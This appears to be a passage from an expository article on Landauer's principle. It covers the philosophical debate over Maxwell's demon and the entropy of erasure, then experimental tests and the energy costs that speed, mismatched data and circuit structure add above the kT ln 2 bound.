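Bennett granted that the objection had "some justice" and argued more modestly that the principle is useful for teaching, because it corrects the belief that every measurement or copying step must dissipate about kT, and because people want to see exactly how a proposed demon fails. One of his own examples needs no information. Dennis Gabor had designed an engine that catches a molecule at one end of a long cylinder and then lets it expand by a factor X, yielding kT ln X of work. A trap that dissipates energy E when it springs also runs backwards with probability e^(−E/kT). If E is more than kT ln X, the engine uses more energy than it produces, and if E is less, the engine runs in reverse.

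Earman and Norton are right about the demon, since no one can defend the second law with a principle that depends on it. Their dilemma is a much weaker objection to the Landauer bound as a statement about computers, because a consequence of the second law is as reliable as the law itself. Maroney (2005), in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, takes a similar position, accepting Landauer's account of erasure as "essentially correct" while holding that dealing with the demon does not require it. Reeb and Wolf's quantum derivation does not escape the dilemma on Norton's terms. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, counts a proof as "sound" in a limited sense if it uses standard results of thermal physics equivalent to the second law, as Reeb and Wolf do when they assume a reservoir in a thermal state.

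### The entropy of an unknown bit

Norton also disputes the step that assigns a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 k ln 2 more entropy than a known bit. In thermal physics, the probabilities in −k Σ p ln p describe what a system does over time. A molecule free to roam a cylinder, for example, spends half its time in each half. Norton calls such probabilities dynamic. A stored bit stays in one state, so a probability of ½ describes only someone's uncertainty about it. Norton calls this probability static and denies that it contributes any thermodynamic entropy.

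In Szilard's cylinder, the molecule is on the left with probability ½ both before and after the partition is removed. Yet removing the partition is irreversible and raises the entropy by k ln 2. Norton argues that the entropy before the removal must therefore have been that of a molecule confined to half the cylinder, whether or not anyone knew which half. If so, Landauer's state-counting argument would fail at the start, because a memory holding an unknown bit would have no more states open to it than one holding a known bit.

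In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) reply by imagining a hundred cylinders, each containing a one-molecule gas. If a piston has compressed every gas into the right half, a single fixed procedure can extract work from all of them. If a partition has instead trapped each molecule on a random side, the same procedure puts the piston on the wrong side about half the time. The piston then compresses the gas, which uses up work, so the procedure gains nothing on average. They conclude that entropy should depend on what is known about the state, because thermodynamics concerns how people can use matter to do work.

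The central question is whether entropy belongs to a device alone or also depends on what an operator can do with it. Under both conventions, erasing a fair bit with the least possible heat releases kT ln 2 into the bath. Under Norton's convention this creates k ln 2 of entropy, while under Sagawa's it creates none and moves k ln 2 from the memory to the bath.

### A proof from a cycle

Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005), in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, gave a proof that does not treat ignorance of a system's state as entropy. They openly take the sound option, assuming that no cycle can, on average, turn heat from a single bath into work. They show that a device that reset bits while releasing less heat than Landauer's principle requires would make such a cycle possible.

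A device resets both 0 and 1 to 0, and for simplicity we assume its two states have equal entropy. A box containing one molecule is beside it.

1. Slide a partition into the box, so that the molecule is on the left with probability q and on the right with probability 1 − q.
2. Leave the device at 0 if the molecule is on the left, and set it to 1 if the molecule is on the right. The device started in a known state, so this can be thermodynamically reversible.
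3. Let the state of the device decide which piston to bring in, and let the molecule expand to fill the box. This turns −kT ln q of heat into work if the molecule was on the left, and −kT ln(1 − q) if it was on the right.
4. Run the device's reset, which releases heat Q₀ if it held a 0 and Q₁ if it held a 1.

Everything is now back where it began, so the average heat released in step 4 must at least match the average heat absorbed in step 3:

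qQ₀ + (1 − q)Q₁ ≥ −kT [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

Here q is the long-run fraction of cycles in which the roaming molecule is caught on the left, not a guess about anyone's data. With the partition in the middle, q is ½, and the average of Q₀ and Q₁ is at least kT ln 2.

The inequality must hold wherever one puts the partition, which makes it stronger than it looks. Choosing the most demanding q gives

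e^(−Q₀/kT) + e^(−Q₁/kT) ≤ 1.

A device that releases only 0.1 kT of energy when it resets a 0 must therefore release at least 2.35 kT when it resets a 1. Reducing the energy released for one value raises the minimum for the other, and neither amount can be zero.

### Norton's counterexample and the replies

In a 2011 paper, Norton welcomes this proof as an advance but argues that its assumptions contradict one another. Steps 2 and 3 let an operator detect where a molecule is and act on the result without releasing heat. If the memory is also a molecule in a divided cylinder, the operator in step 4 could detect whether that molecule is on the right and, if so, enclose it in a small box and slide it to the left. The memory ends on the left either way and no heat flows in this step, so each full cycle turns kT ln 2 of heat into work. A slower method is to remove and reinsert the partition whenever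 the molecule is found on the right. After ten attempts, the chance that the molecule has ended up on the left exceeds 0.999.

Norton does not believe either scheme would work. He uses them to reduce the proof to absurdity, since assumptions that permit a working demon cannot be combined with a law that forbids one. He thinks the fault lies in a habit of ignoring thermal fluctuations, and he has based a separate argument against the whole field on that habit.

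Bennett had already answered an earlier version of the scheme. The demon runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each routine alone is reversible. But both lead back to the same starting instruction, and joining two paths loses information just as erasing a bit does. He showed why this requires work, using a mechanism proposed by another critic, Orly Shenker, in which turning a gear pushes a sliding key to a central position from either side. Because gear teeth always leave a little play, the key can suddenly rattle over twice its previous range when the two routes join. This free expansion raises the entropy by k ln 2, and the gear must then do work to confine the key again.

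Ladyman and Robertson make a related objection to the 2011 version. In a controlled operation, one bit determines what happens to another and survives to the end, but in Norton's sliding step the memory controls an operation on itself. Norton had suggested that a robot could carry out the step and then return to its ready state, needing the data only at the moment of triggering. Ladyman and Robertson reply that the robot must hold a trace of what it detected while it acts, and must then be reset too. If the robot keeps the trace, the memory has been reset with the help of a copy, and that operation is logically reversible and need not generate heat. They also reject the repeated removal of the partition, because it can fail and the proof covers only operations with a definite outcome.

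Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, replied that it does not matter whether the step counts as a controlled operation. He argued that it is a physical process assembled from permitted parts, and that fluctuations would ruin the rest of the framework anyway.

Ladyman and Robertson have the stronger argument on the narrower point. If the robot and memory end in the same state from two different starting states, the reversed process would have to lead from one state to two, which deterministic mechanics forbids. Norton (2025) proves almost exactly this in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, showing that no thermodynamically reversible procedure can take two states to one if it also leaves the surroundings the same in both cases. The proof from a cycle never needed the operation that causes the contradiction. But Norton was right to complain that nobody had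 written down which operations the field allows, and Ladyman and Robertson credit his criticism with exposing gaps in earlier arguments.

### What the dispute changes in the number

Most of these disagreements do not affect the figure of kT ln 2. They concern why the bound holds: whether the demon must generate entropy when it measures or when it erases its memory, whether defending the second law requires the concept of information, and whether an unknown bit has extra entropy. Norton's 2025 paper derives the same figure without using information. Mechanics preserves the volume of possible states, so a final state that must accommodate everything that began as 0 and everything that began as 1 needs at least their combined volume. If the two initial states have equal volumes, this doubles the volume, raises the entropy by k ln 2 and, in the standard case, releases kT ln 2 of heat into the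 bath.

That result applies to what Norton calls strong erasure, which uses one procedure for both values and leaves the surroundings in the same condition whichever value it erased. If the surroundings may differ, he finds no minimum. He gives the example of turning Szilard's cylinder by ninety degrees, so that left and right become up and down. The molecule's horizontal position then no longer depends on the bit, but its height does. Defenders of Landauer would call this moving a bit, which they agree can be done without dissipation.

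The two sides give different figures for the minimum work needed to erase a biased bit. For a bit that is 1 nine times in ten, the standard formula gives 0.33 kT, while Norton's analysis of strong erasure still gives 0.69 kT. Norton writes that he knows of no procedure that reaches the lower value. The bead experiment by Gavrilov and colleagues counts against him, because the work matched Shannon's curve and the virtual wells followed the same schedule wherever the bead began.

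The inequality from the cycle proof reconciles the two figures. A procedure tuned to this biased bit can release 0.11 kT when it erases a 1 and 2.30 kT when it erases a 0. The average is 0.33 kT, the minimum the inequality allows. This is not strong erasure, because the bath ends up very slightly warmer after a 0 than after a 1. If the heat must be the same for both values, the inequality sets a minimum of kT ln 2 for each, whatever their probabilities. Engineers have little reason to require equal heat, so the lower figure is the relevant minimum in practice.

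Fluctuations could change the number much more, but only upwards. Norton holds that completing any step on the molecular scale produces entropy well beyond k ln 2, whether or not the step erases anything. In *Shakin' All Over*, Myrvold (2020) set out to prove Landauer's principle without neglecting fluctuations, and found that taking n distinguishable states to one dissipates at least k ln n on average. In a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) say their two analyses are compatible, because Myrvold's result is a minimum for erasure and Norton's is the additional entropy produced in getting any process to finish.

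## Experiments on the heat of erasing a bit

Nobody tested the Landauer bound directly until 2012, fifty-one years after Landauer proposed it. The main difficulty was the tiny amount of heat. The minimum at 300 K, 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, would warm a cubic micrometre of water by less than a billionth of a degree. Most experimenters therefore built memories with a moving part they could track, acted on by forces they knew, and calculated the heat from the part's path instead of using a thermometer.

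### Heat from a path

Suppose the ball in the two-well landscape is a bead in water, and U(x, t) is the height of the landscape, in units of energy, at position x and time t. If the operator reshapes the landscape while the bead stays put, the change in height beneath the bead is the work done on it. If the bead moves while the landscape stays fixed, it releases heat into the water as it descends and absorbs heat from the water as it climbs, in an amount equal to the change in height. For example, if the operator raises the floor under the bead by 2 kT and the bead then slides down by 1.5 kT, the operator has done 2 kT of work and the water has received 1.5 kT of heat.

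Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit this method to Ken Sekimoto. One divides the run into short steps and adds up the work:

W = Σ [U(xₙ, tₙ₊₁) − U(xₙ, tₙ)].

Over a full cycle the average heat equals the average work, so an experimenter can measure either one.

### A bead in a laser trap

Antoine Bérut, Sergio Ciliberto and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. They used a focused laser beam to attract a glass bead two micrometres across. They switched the beam 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, which created two wells for the bead. At high laser power, the energy barrier between the wells was over 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds on average to cross it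 unaided.

To erase the bit, they cut the laser power until the barrier was about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead toward one chosen well, and then restored the power. They repeated this a few hundred times at each of several speeds. Slower erasures released less heat, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The average at each speed was uncertain by about 0.15 kT.

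The erasure sometimes failed because the bead hopped back while the barrier was rising, so Bérut and colleagues averaged the heat only over the successful runs. In one 40-second procedure that succeeded only 80% of the time, the average over all the runs was 0.26 kT, above the minimum of 0.19 kT for an erasure that fails one time in five. The successful runs alone averaged 0.59 kT, which makes the procedure appear to violate the bound of 0.69 kT for a complete erasure. The team measured only the heat from the dragging force and used simulations to estimate the rest, which came to about a tenth of the bound.

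### A control that erases nothing

Jun and colleagues avoided the failed erasures by using a feedback trap, in which a computer creates the wells. Traps of this kind were later used to test Shannon's formula for biased bits. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, and the computer updated the force on it every 10 milliseconds. The barrier between the wells was 13 kT at the start and end of each cycle, high enough to make accidental crossings negligible. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work to erase a bit was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

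They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the landscape. The particle ended up in either well at random, so there were two possible values both before and after. The extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the barrier slowly therefore takes almost no work, and the 0.7 kT comes from reducing two possible values to one. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a similar contrast in another device, where a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated only 0.01 kT. It also describes a working Szilard engine, made from two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, that extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit.

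Experiments like these show that a careful procedure can approach the bound from above. The claim that no procedure can go below it still rests on theory, because experiments cannot rule out a better procedure.

### Single runs below the bound

The bound applies to averages. *Memory erasure in small systems* (Dillenschneider and Lutz, 2008) predicted, before any of these tests, that many single runs would fall below it. In one of its simulations, 7.4% of the runs that had to move the particle to the other well released less heat than kT ln 2. Thermal fluctuations had pushed the particle toward that well, so the landscape did less work on it. Jun and colleagues observed such cycles in their trap, including some in which the work was negative.

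The Jarzynski equality, a general result about work in small systems, explains why the average nevertheless stays above the bound. For a complete erasure of a fair bit with equal wells,

⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = ½,

where the angle brackets mean an average over many runs. The right-hand side is ½ because erasure halves the number of states open to the particle. An average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, so e^(−⟨W⟩/kT) is at most ½, and the average work ⟨W⟩ is at least kT ln 2. Cheap runs must be offset by expensive ones. If half the runs took 0.2 kT each, for example, and the others all took the same amount, that amount would have to be 1.71 kT, and the average would be 0.95 kT.

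The equality also limits how often a single run can use less work than the bound. A run whose work falls short of the bound by at least q contributes at least ½e^(q/kT) to an average that equals ½, so the probability of such a run is at most e^(−q/kT). For a shortfall of 5 kT, that is about 1 in 148. A given shortfall per bit becomes much less likely as the number of bits grows. If a computer erases a million independent bits, the probability that the total work falls short of the bound by at least 0.01 kT per bit is at most e^(−10,000).

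Bérut and colleagues tested the equality with their bead. They averaged e^(−W/kT) over the successful runs and converted the average back into an energy. This energy was close to kT ln 2 for every duration except the shortest, five seconds, even where the ordinary average heat was about twice the bound.

### Wells of different sizes

In theory, erasing a bit into the larger of two unequal wells takes less than kT ln 2 of work. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016) tested this with a glass bead in a feedback trap in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*. The bead started in either well with equal probability. When the right-hand well was twice as large as the left, erasing into it took 0.25 ± 0.07 kT, compared with 0.72 ± 0.08 kT for equal wells. The theoretical minimum for the unequal wells is kT(ln 2 − ½ ln 2), or 0.35 kT, before a small correction for the trap's finite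 time steps. Erasing into the smaller well took more than kT ln 2, as predicted.

The predicted work reaches zero at a ratio of four, but the experiment stopped at three. The bound still holds over a full cycle of writing and erasing, so the low figures do not violate it.

The order of the steps also mattered. The successful procedure made the wells equal before lowering the barrier. When Gavrilov and Bechhoefer lowered the barrier between unequal wells, the work was higher no matter how slowly they did it, because the bead's probability spread freely from one well to the other, like gas rushing between vessels at different pressures. They found a similar flaw in the procedure that Dillenschneider and Lutz had simulated, which began tilting the landscape before the barrier was down.

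### Magnetic bits

A bead in water is a convenient model of a bit, but it isn't a practical computer component. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014, final version 2016) used nickel-iron alloy magnets less than 100 nanometres across. Each magnet's magnetization is stable in either direction along its long axis. A magnetic field across that axis removes the energy barrier between the two directions, and a second field along the long axis then sets the bit.

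The energy a magnet absorbs as a field rises and falls equals the area of the loop in a graph of its magnetisation against the field. Hong and colleagues measured the magnetisation from its effect on reflected laser light, and subtracted the loop area for one field from that for the other. The average of five trials at 300 K was 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules (10^-21 joules), or about 1.45 kT, which is slightly more than two standard deviations above the bound. A second set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules, or about 1.0 kT. They attribute the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about one degree.

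The laser spot covered about 10,000 magnets, so the result is an average over many bits and does not show fluctuations in any one of them. The second set covered temperatures from 300 to 400 K, but the change in heat with temperature was smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment therefore supports the size of the bound at room temperature but does not test whether the bound is proportional to temperature.

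### One atom, and a cloud of atoms

In all the tests described so far, the bath was far larger than the memory. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, made both from a single calcium ion held by electric fields. Two of the ion's internal states stored the bit, and its vibration along one direction served as the heat bath. A 33-microsecond laser pulse moved the ion from the upper state to the lower one and passed energy to the vibration.

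The vibration can absorb energy only in fixed steps, or quanta, of 6.7 × 10^-28 joules. At 18 microkelvin, one of the temperatures used, a quantum is 2.7 kT. An ideal erasure adds a quantum about half the time, so the average heat is well above 0.69 kT. Yan and colleagues found that the heat exceeded the fall in the bit's entropy, and by more at lower temperatures. The heat matched Reeb and Wolf's equality, which adds terms for the disturbance of the bath and for the correlations between bath and memory, but the team estimated the correlations instead of measuring them.

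Despite this extra heat, the ideal minimum is the same for a quantum bit and a classical one. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) proves this, but also finds that a single quantum system needs more precise control and more time to reach the same quality of erasure.

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025) extended the test to a system of many interacting particles in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*. They trapped ultracold rubidium atoms in two parallel clouds, close enough for atoms to tunnel between them. They then raised a barrier between the clouds within about two milliseconds and followed the disturbance for up to 65 milliseconds. They reconstructed the state along the clouds' 49-micrometre length from the patterns the clouds made when released, treating one stretch as the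 memory and the rest as its surroundings.

Aimet and colleagues calculated the entropy production in this experiment in two ways, from the energy passed to the surroundings and the entropy change of the chosen stretch, and from the correlations and the disturbance of the surroundings. The two results agreed, but most of the entropy production came from the entropy change, and the energy term was small. The experiment therefore supports a generalised form of Reeb and Wolf's equality in a complicated quantum system, but it did not erase a bit or measure kT ln 2.

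### A vortex in a superconductor

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) reported on a memory that might work alongside quantum computers, since both need very low temperatures. Its moving part is a vortex, a whirlpool of current that carries magnetic flux through a superconducting film. Defects in the film pin the vortex, and two pinning sites a few nanometres apart form a double well. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth at 4.2 K while a magnetic sensor tracked it. The vortex lagged behind the force whenever it had to jump between wells, so the researchers could calculate the work per cycle from the size of the lag.

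With a strong drive, the work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer bound at 4.2 K, or about 1.6 × 10^-22 joules. This was not an erasure, because the sinusoidal force carried the vortex across and back in every cycle, always from a known position. An erasure starts from an unknown value and makes at most one crossing.

Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure with the same wells. At 150 kilohertz, it used about five times the energy of the bound. This figure excludes the energy needed to return the wells to their resting state, because the simulation ended with them still tilted. They project that a practical device could run at up to 250 megahertz for about ten times the bound, but they have not built one. Refrigeration would add to all these figures.

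At low frequencies and in some wells, the measured work per cycle fell below the bound. In those conditions the vortex was hopping between the wells by itself thousands of times a second, so it could not have stored a bit for a full cycle. In the simulations of a true erasure, the work stayed above the bound even at these frequencies.

### Erasing a bit for 0.54 kT

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used an average of 0.54 kT to erase a bit with equal wells, 22% below the bound. Their memory was a microscopic springboard that vibrates about 1,270 times a second. A voltage pulled it toward one of two resting positions, and a controller reversed the voltage whenever the springboard crossed the midpoint, which created two wells. With this arrangement, slow erasures took kT ln 2.

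They then made the controller wait until the springboard was about 0.17 nanometres past the midpoint before switching. By then the springboard had climbed a little further up the side of its old well, and the switch dropped it to a lower point in the new one. Each delayed switch removed energy from the springboard, up to about a third of kT when the resting positions were a nanometre either side of the midpoint. The springboard became colder than the air around it, so erasing the bit took less work. Switching early heated the springboard and raised the work needed to about 0.9 kT.

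This does not violate the second law, because the controller acts as a Maxwell's demon. It must store which well the springboard came from in order to switch at the right time, and the measured work does not include the work needed to erase that record. Dago and Bellon consider the extreme case of a very large delay. The springboard would never leave its first well while the wells merged, and the measured work would be zero. But the controller would still hold the bit, and erasing it there would take kT ln 2 of work.

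### The energy of the controls

All the bit-erasure experiments leave out the energy used by their control equipment. Jun and colleagues explicitly exclude the computer, the camera and the lighting because the bound concerns only the work done on the particle and the heat that reaches its surroundings. That is reasonable for a test of the physics, but the omitted energy is large. The laser in the 2012 experiment ran at 15 milliwatts while the water dragged the bead. Over 30 seconds it used 0.45 joules, more than 10^20 times the Landauer bound.

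Hong and colleagues acknowledge that any practical magnetic memory would also lose energy in producing the fields. A single field can reset thousands of magnets at once, which divides this loss among them, but only because they are all being set to the same value. A computer also has to change some bits and leave others alone, depending on the data, and must power the circuits that do this. None of these experiments counted the energy used by such circuits, so they confirm the minimum for the memory itself but don't show that a complete machine could come near it.

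## Costs above the bound from speed, wrong assumptions and circuit structure

The experiments on beads and magnets came close to kT ln 2 only because the experimenters worked slowly or extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure. A computer has to finish on time, and it runs the same circuits on whatever data arrive and divides each calculation among small parts that each handle a few bits. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call the Landauer bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because a device can reach it only if its designer is free to use any physical process. Restrictions on the process generally add entropy production, which is irreversible.

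### Friction and the cost of speed

Suppose the operator drags the ball of the two-well memory a distance Δx through water in a time τ. The ball moves at about Δx/τ, so friction resists it with a force γΔx/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient. Force times distance gives γ(Δx)²/τ of work, all of which becomes heat. Halving the time therefore doubles the loss. Einstein's relation D = kT/γ puts the loss in units of thermal energy:

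excess work / kT ≈ (Δx)²/(Dτ).

The diffusion coefficient D measures how fast the ball wanders when only molecules push it. With no barrier in the way, the ball would take roughly (Δx)²/D to wander a distance Δx. An erasure comes close to the bound only if it lasts much longer than that.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, turned this estimate into firm limits. They assumed that the operator can give the landscape any shape at any moment, and looked for the least average work W that erases a fair bit completely in time τ. They found that

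ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var/(Dτ),

where Var is the variance of the ball's position before the erasure. For two narrow wells a distance Δx apart, Var is (Δx)²/4.

The excess on the right is four times the excess on the left because the best slow and fast procedures move the ball different distances. A slow erasure moves the ball to the bottom of the correct well. The most efficient fast erasure pushes it just past the midpoint, puts up a barrier behind it and lets it slide down afterwards. The ball then travels half as far in the same time, and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

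The bead in the 2012 experiment was two micrometres across, which gives it a D of about 0.26 square micrometres per second in water by the standard formula for drag on a sphere. With wells one micrometre apart, the excess in a slow erasure is at most about 1.9 kT divided by the duration in seconds. It equals kT ln 2 at 2.8 seconds and soon becomes the larger part of the work for faster erasures. Erasing the same bit in a millisecond would take nearly 500 kT even with the best possible procedure. The excess is lower in smaller memories, since wells a hundredth as far apart would cut it ten-thousandfold even if D stayed the same.

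Experimenters cannot fully control the landscape. The ideal procedures contain sudden jumps and nearly vertical steps, which laboratory equipment cannot reproduce exactly. Proesmans and colleagues calculated that the excess was 5.7 times the optimum for slow erasure in the 2012 experiment and 3.1 times in Jun and colleagues' feedback trap. With the 2012 procedure, the excess would equal the bound if erasure took about 14 seconds.

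Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculated how much more work erasure takes with simpler controls. Their operator can only tilt the landscape and raise or lower the barrier by adding or removing a smooth bowl shape. For very fast, nearly perfect erasure, the minimum excess work is then Var/(Dτ), twice the minimum under full control. These controls shift and squeeze the whole range of possible positions, so they also waste work on a ball that was already in the correct well. The excess is still inversely proportional to the duration, and in the fast limit it does not depend on the detailed shape of the wells.

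This rule assumes that friction doesn't depend on how hard the operator pushes, and it may fail in electronic memories. Chen and Limmer cite a 2025 calculation by Basile and Proesmans in which a static memory cell can be erased arbitrarily fast with finite dissipation.

### Memories with little friction

A bead in water stops almost as soon as the force on it stops, but a springboard in air keeps swinging because it loses little energy to friction in each swing. Physicists call a system like the springboard underdamped. Lower friction reduces the energy lost at a given speed, but it also makes heat leave the springboard slowly.

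Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, studied a memory like Dago and Bellon's, a springboard that vibrates 1,090 times a second. In their simulations of a standard procedure, the work for slow erasures exceeded kT ln 2 by 4.2 kT times the vibration period divided by the erasure's duration. This excess equals kT ln 2 when an erasure lasts about 5.6 milliseconds, whereas the bead needs about 500 times as long to reach the same excess.

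In an erasure shorter than about two vibrations, the springboard has no time to pass its heat to the air. Squeezing two possible wells into one then heats the springboard, ideally to twice the starting temperature, and takes at least kT of work instead of 0.69 kT. The standard procedure also becomes unreliable, because the hot springboard can end up in the wrong well.

Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on the simulation to find better procedures, then ran them on the real springboard. There, when the erasure took place within a single vibration, the standard procedure left some runs in the wrong well, while the learned procedure put nearly all of them in the right one. At high speed the work rose much more slowly than the fit to slow erasures predicts. The team also derived an idealised procedure with an excess of about 1.1 kT times the period divided by the duration, roughly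 a quarter of the standard figure. Neither the simulated nor the measured erasures reached it, probably because the equipment can produce only a limited range of landscapes.

For quantum memories, the thesis *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) derives a correction to the bound that remains even when memory and bath interact strongly, because reaching thermal equilibrium takes a minimum time. Neuser and colleagues calculate that a single quantum bit, allowed a fixed number of cooling steps, cannot be reset beyond a certain reliability, and that the heat grows without limit as the reliability approaches this maximum. A classical bit stored as the majority value of many small parts avoids this limit because all the parts can cool at the same time, so adding more of them makes the reset more reliable without making it slower.

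Erasure time and heat can also depend on the memory's starting state. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Quantum Mpemba Speedups in the Thermodynamics of Landauer Erasure*, finds that in a three-level quantum model, a memory prepared at a higher temperature can sometimes reach the target state sooner and release less heat than a colder one. This happens when the component that relaxes slowest is smaller in the hotter state. The comparison counts only heat released after erasure starts, so it omits any energy needed to prepare the memory.

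### The clock

Every figure so far leaves out the clock that times the controls. *Quantum computers may pay a price for keeping time* (Mabey, 2026) describes a theoretical machine by Florian Meier and colleagues that has a memory, a stored program, a register that counts steps, and an internal quantum clock that drives it without outside signals. If the clock ticks slightly early or late, the machine applies a gate for the wrong length of time and the result is slightly wrong. Longer programs accumulate more of these errors. A more precise clock reduces them, but it usually has to produce more entropy.

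This dissipation does not depend on erasing anything, so it affects logically reversible gates too. In a large machine, one clock can time many gates at once, which would make the clock's dissipation per gate small.

### A reset tuned for the wrong data

A reset can reach the bound for only one mix of 0s and 1s, however slowly it runs, because lowering the heat for one value raises the minimum for the other, as the earlier proof from a cycle showed. Condon and colleagues use a general form of this constraint. If Q(x) is the average heat a gate releases on input x, in units of kT ln 2, then the sum of 2^(−Q(x)) over all the inputs that lead to the same output can be at most 1. Once the sum reaches 1, a designer can lower the heat for the most common of these inputs only by accepting more heat for the rest.

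When the real inputs differ from those the designer expected, the gate produces extra entropy. David Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky named this the mismatch cost. Let p be the real input probabilities, p* the ones that suit the gate best, and f(p) and f(p*) the output probabilities that result. In units of k ln 2,

mismatch cost = D(p‖p*) − D(f(p)‖f(p*)),

where D(p‖p*) = Σ p log₂(p/p*) measures how far the real probabilities are from the expected ones. The details of the hardware enter only through p*. A logically reversible gate has no mismatch cost, because it relabels the possible inputs without merging any, and the two terms are equal.

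Take a reset tuned for fair bits and feed it bits that are 1 nine times in ten. The first term is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

The output is always 0, as the designer expected, so the second term is zero and the reset wastes 0.531 kT ln 2 per bit, or 1.5 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. Subtracting the minimum heat from the actual heat gives the same figure, because the reset releases kT ln 2 whether the bit is 0 or 1, and erasing a bit with this bias has to release only 0.469 kT ln 2.

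The reverse mistake wastes more. A reset tuned for bits that are 1 nine times in ten releases 0.152 units for a 1 and 3.322 for a 0. On fair bits, it releases an average of 1.737 units per bit and wastes 0.737 of them. If the bits are in fact 0 nine times in ten, it wastes an average of 2.54 units per bit. A reset tuned for fair bits never wastes more than one unit per bit, so it is the safe choice when the designer does not know the bits' distribution.

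Ordinary computers can hardly avoid some mismatch, because a clocked chip applies the same physical process in every cycle while the probabilities of its data change. Wolpert and colleagues point out that any such periodic process must produce some entropy. The amount is negligible in present chips, because a CMOS gate loses thousands of kT by dumping its charge, whatever the data, while the mismatch loss per bit is usually around kT. Tuning the process to the data would matter only in machines that had already eliminated nearly all other losses.

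### Correlated bits in separate parts

Even a perfectly tuned reset wastes energy if the bit it erases is correlated with another bit that the reset cannot use. When Alice erased her copy of a bit that Bob also held, she released kT ln 2 of heat unnecessarily. The waste is smaller when the bits are only partly correlated. Suppose two bits are each fair but agree nine times in ten. Together they have 1.469 bits of entropy, so erasing them jointly must release at least 1.469 kT ln 2 of heat. Two separate resets, each tuned for a fair bit, release 2 kT ln 2 and so waste 0.531 kT ln 2.

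A device that handles both bits can avoid the waste. It first replaces the second bit with the XOR of the two, which is logically reversible. The second bit is now 0 nine times in ten, so erasing it with a reset tuned for that bias takes 0.469 units. Erasing the first bit takes one more unit, for a total of 1.469.

The general rule uses mutual information, which is the entropy of two things counted separately minus their entropy counted together. When a gate acts on some of a circuit's wires, the entropy production in units of k ln 2 is

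(entropy production if the gate's inputs were independent of the other wires) + I_before − I_after,

where I is the mutual information between the gate's wires and all the others. The drop in I is called the modularity cost, because it comes from building a computation out of self-contained modules. In the example, I falls from 0.531 to zero with the first erasure.

### Two circuits for the same AND

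Condon and colleagues apply this accounting to whole circuits. They require a circuit to finish with the answer on its output wires and zeros everywhere else, so that the total includes the heat from clearing leftover data. They also assume that every gate runs infinitely slowly and releases the least heat possible for its own inputs.

The first example is the AND of n fair, independent bits, which is 1 only if every input is 1. The circuits use one kind of gate that writes the AND of two bits onto a blank wire and keeps both inputs, and another that erases a single bit. The first operation need not release heat. A shallow tree combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A serial chain combines the first two inputs, then combines the result with each remaining input in turn.

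Computing an AND and then erasing its two inputs wastes exactly the entropy of the output, because the erasures don't use the information the output contains about the inputs. For two fair inputs, the separate erasures release 2 units of heat. The output still has 0.811 bits of entropy, so the entropy has fallen by only 1.189 bits and the other 0.811 units of heat are waste.

The first layer of the tree has n/2 such gates, so the tree wastes at least 0.41n units. In the chain, only the early results are much in doubt. The AND of ten fair bits, for example, is 1 only once in 1,024 times, so its entropy is just 0.011 bits. The chain's total waste is therefore less than 2.2 units, however long it is. The formulas give the following figures for 1,024 inputs.

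| | Shallow tree | Serial chain |
|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Bits erased | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| Successive AND steps | 10 | 1,023 |
| Heat released (units of kT ln 2) | 1,530 | 1,026 |
| Entropy production (units of k ln 2) | 506 | 2.2 |

Counting erased bits at kT ln 2 each would give 2,046 units for both circuits. That count hides the difference between the circuits and overstates the heat of both, because many of the erased bits are nearly certain to be 0. Earlier work on energy-efficient algorithms used a similar count. It assigned energy to each irreversible operation according to how many inputs the operation merges, and treated those inputs as equally likely. The new accounting also separates heat that offsets a real fall in entropy from heat that is lost.

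The result applies only to these gates. A gate that replaced two inputs directly with their AND could release 1.189 units of heat and waste nothing. The figures also assume that no other copy of the input survives. If the computer keeps one, erasing the circuit's copy does not lower the total entropy, and all the heat in the table counts as entropy production. The chain then wastes 1,026 units, about two thirds as much as the tree.

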